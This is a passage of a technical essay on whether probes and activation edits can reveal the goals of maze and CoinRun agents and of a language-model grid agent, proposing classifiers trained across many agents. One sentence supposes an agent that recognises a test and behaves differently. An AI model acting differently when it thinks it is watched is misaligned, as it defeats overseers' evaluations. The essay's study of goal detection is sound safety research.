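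They then looked for activations in the network that track the cheese. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw a patch of high activation that moved when they moved the cheese. This shows that the agent represents the cheese. To find out whether it uses these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels with values from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The lower figure is a rough estimate of how much any such replacement disturbs the agent, so most of the effect seems to come from the cheese's position.

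In another test, they set just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network, in one of these channels, to a high value. This often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably encode the cheese's location too.

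It seems right that these channels hold only the agent's belief about where the cheese is, and that a belief isn't a goal. But that belief steers the agent towards the cheese only if the later layers use it that way. The edits show that they do in at least some mazes, but don't show how.

Edits that have no effect are harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues computed a "top-right vector", the difference in activations between a maze with a path to the extreme upper right and the same maze without one. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away, even though the agent often goes there. They also computed a "cheese vector" from the same maze with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did nothing. A researcher who had tried only the two edits that failed might have concluded that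 neither the corner nor the cheese influenced the agent.

### A channel with a misleading name

The tests at decision squares relied on mazes where heading for the cheese requires a different move from heading for the corner. In the agent's training mazes, both usually require the same move until the agent is close to the corner.

Another experiment on the same network compared two mazes that differed by one piece of wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. A channel in the last convolutional layer was far more active when the path led up. In mazes like those used in training, when this channel was highly active, the cheese was nearly always up, and the agent went up. When the cheese lay elsewhere and the channel was highly active, the agent still went up in 95% of mazes, but it usually missed the cheese. Changing the channel's values in 1,000 mazes with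 the cheese in the lower right corner raised the share in which the agent reached the cheese from 40% to 52%.

The channel pushes the agent upwards. An edit in a training maze could have shown that, but not whether the channel represented the direction of the cheese or of the corner. An edit does put the network into an off-diagonal state, and the researcher then observes the agent's own move rather than a label she wrote. But she has to know beforehand which activations represent the cheese, and to find that out she needs mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

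Even "the corner" may be the wrong description of the goal, since an agent that ends up there might just prefer to move up. Trim and Grayston (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) tested a related agent at a spot where it could go up or take a step left that brought it closer to the corner. The two descriptions predict different moves there, and the agent went left with a probability of 96%, though this is only one maze.

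If an agent has several targets, its network may not have a separate channel for each. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to this case and reports that the agent selects its target mainly through regions of strongly negative activation, which become much more positive as the agent collects things. Separate probes could locate every target in such an agent without showing which one it will pursue next.

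### The goal square and the agent's aim

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for goals inside the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model receives a grid as text, with one token per cell, and has to reach the goal cell one move at a time. The grids are 7 to 15 cells wide and contain varying amounts of wall.

To find the model's map of the grid, the researchers gave a probe some of the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell. The probe had to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. A small nonlinear network used as the probe was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe reached at most 39%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

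The comparison doesn't establish this, because the probe takes the coordinates as numerical inputs. Let f be a linear probe's score for "goal" minus its score for "open". With the activations fixed, f changes by the same amount with every step to the right, so its value at any cell is the average of its values at the cells to the left and right. If the probe correctly scores "open" higher at both of those neighbours, f is negative at both, so it is also negative at the cell between them. The probe therefore can't correctly label both a goal and the open cells to its left and right, whatever the activations contain. A separate linear probe for each cell would make a fairer comparison.

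The nonlinear probe recognised 83% to 99% of the goal squares, though it gave the same label to many cells nearby. But "goal" here means the square that the grid marks as the goal, and the label would still be correct if the prompt told the agent to avoid that square. In the grids used for these probes, the agent had a single destination, so the marked square was presumably also the one it was trying to reach. A probe trained on such grids can't separate the two meanings, for the same reason that a CoinRun probe can't separate the coin from the end of the level.

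The researchers created grids where the marked goal and the agent's aim might differ. In one set, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. In another set, they removed the door but left the key, and the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but three quarters of those went towards the key. When a grid offered two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

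The map probe couldn't have revealed this attraction, because "key" isn't one of its five labels. Adding the label might show where the model represents the key, but not whether the agent is heading for it.

The agent's mistakes offer some evidence about what it was trying to do. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal in the true grid were optimal in the map the probe decoded. This suggests that the agent was often aiming for the goal but was slightly wrong about where things were. But some of this agreement would arise by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in open ground.

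The researchers also ran a causal test, replacing activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal square was elsewhere. The model's choice of move didn't change when they did this in a single layer, at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map. It changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or at the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal much about the map that the probes had found. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and say the causal link remains to be established.

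A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how important something is to the agent. After the model had reasoned about its move, the goal's location became harder to decode, even though the agent was about to act on it. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of the probe for the agent's next move rose from about 42% to 66%.

The probe that predicted moves comes closer to measuring pursuit, because it concerns what the agent will do. It had to output the next ten moves at once, so it couldn't build a plan from its own earlier predictions. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But it was trained with the agent's own moves as labels.

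### The label already answers the question

The researcher cares about the label "this agent pursues the coin", but she can't train a probe on it in place of "coin here" if she has only a single CoinRun agent with one fixed goal. The label has the same value in every state, so the probe has no contrast to learn from.

The maze agent does provide contrast, because it goes for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. But she has to let the agent run through those mazes to label them, and then she already knows where it went. She can't label its goal this way in ordinary training mazes, since both goals lead to nearly the same moves.

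This is a second circularity, separate from the problem of identical labels. The behaviour used to label the agent's goal already shows which goal it pursues, so a probe trained on those labels adds no further evidence. The probe might still be useful for predicting a potentially harmful action early enough to stop it.

### Labelling agents instead of states

The behaviour of other agents could help avoid this circularity. Suppose the researcher trains 200 CoinRun agents and tests each one in levels where the coin has been moved. She sets gᵢ = 1 if agent i mostly goes for the coin and gᵢ = 0 if it mostly runs to the end of the level. She then shows every agent the same 1,000 ordinary training states and records a summary zᵢ of each agent's internal activity. She fits a classifier to the pairs (zᵢ, gᵢ), checks it on held-out agents, and applies it to a new agent that nobody has tested with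 a moved coin.

The proof about identical labels doesn't rule this out. The coin and the end still coincide in every state in the classifier's data, but each example is now an agent, and "pursues the coin" and "pursues the end" are different labels for it. The tests that produced gᵢ used the decorrelated data.

The method works only if the two kinds of agent differ internally even in states where they behave alike, which is not guaranteed. Suppose again that one activation, u, marks the coin and another, v, marks the end of the level, and that the actor's output is p·u + q·v. One agent has p = 1 and q = 0, so it responds only to the coin, and another has p = 0 and q = 1, so it responds only to the end of the level. In every training state u = v, so if the earlier layers are the same, both agents have the same activations and the same output. No classifier that uses only these can tell the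 agents apart. A classifier can do so easily if it also uses the weights p and q, or a record of how the output changes when the researcher edits u. The summary should therefore include more than activations.

The summaries must also be comparable across agents, but the same hidden unit may represent different things in different agents. One way to handle this is to record how similar an agent's activations are for each pair of states. If each row of a table H holds the activations for one of the 1,000 states, these similarities are the entries of H·Hᵀ, which stay the same when the units are reordered. Starting all the agents from the same pretrained network might also help keep their units aligned.

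Ordinary CoinRun training produces agents that run past the coin, so the researcher also needs agents that pursue it. If she gets them by adding moved coins to their training, the agents that pursue the coin will be exactly those trained on moved coins. This repeats the original problem with agents instead of states, because her classifier may learn to recognise the training procedure rather than the goal. It would then classify any agent from ordinary training as one that runs to the end.

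She needs agents that have the same training but different goals. For example, some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents preferred a red line and others a green one, though their training differed only in the random seed. Such agents also train quickly enough that she could train hundreds of them.

Rare goals would be harder to detect. For example, only one of the 512 agents preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A classifier that correctly classified 95% of agents of each kind would probably flag that agent, but it would also flag about 26 of the others, so about 96% of the agents it flagged would be false positives.

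If the researcher can move the coin for 200 agents, she can usually move it for the new one too, and then she doesn't need the classifier. It would be useful for an agent she can't test, perhaps because its mistakes could do serious harm or because it would recognise the test and behave differently. But such an agent probably differs in size, training or ability from the 200 that the classifier learned from, so there is less reason to trust the classifier on it.

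### Are agents' preferences orderly enough to label?

The scheme also assumes that an agent's preference is stable enough to label. If its choices followed no pattern, we could not predict much about its behavior in one set of tests from a label based on another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides good evidence that preferences can be orderly, at least in simple agents.

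Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many of the agents then trained on a second object, and some trained with a distractor in the maze that had no effect on reward. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first over 100 episodes. The 24 objects, some in a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach, made 276 pairs.

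For the 108 agents that trained without distractors, they checked whether one score per object could describe an agent's choices. If the scores of objects A and B are s(A) and s(B), the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, even though these agents had only trained with one object in the maze. A researcher could therefore label each agent with a short list of scores instead of a single yes or no.

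This doesn't show that one could read the scores from an agent's internals. Brown and Young predict preferences from an agent's training history and never look inside the network. Their model describes an object by a list φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. A simulated agent has ten numbers, w, and gives the object the value φ·Sw, where the matrix S describes how readily each feature gains value and how far features get confused with each other. Simulated training on a goal changes w until the goal's value is close to a fixed level. If w starts at zero, another object φ′ then receives this fraction of the goal's value:

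(φ′·SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Suppose the model represents shape and colour separately, shape with a strength of 2 and colour with a strength of 1. After training on a red cross, a blue cross gets 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring gets 1/5, in proportion to the squares of the strengths. The smallest-norm probe in the CoinRun example divided its score between coin and wall by the same rule.

The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted them only to agents trained in one stage, the model still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried did.

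Any classifier that uses internals should improve on these predictions. If an agent's history already predicts its preferences, a classifier that merely recognises the history adds nothing. A better test would compare agents with the same history and different preferences. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so their agents don't allow this comparison.

Their results also show that "similar training" has to cover more than the type of task. After a second stage of training, agents still gave some value to features they had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal lacked those features. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the earlier maze agents had chosen a yellow gem over a red line. The two experiments used different networks, objects and ways of drawing the mazes, and any of these differences might explain the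 reversal. A classifier fitted to one group of agents could easily be wrong about the other, although both groups had learned to find objects in mazes.
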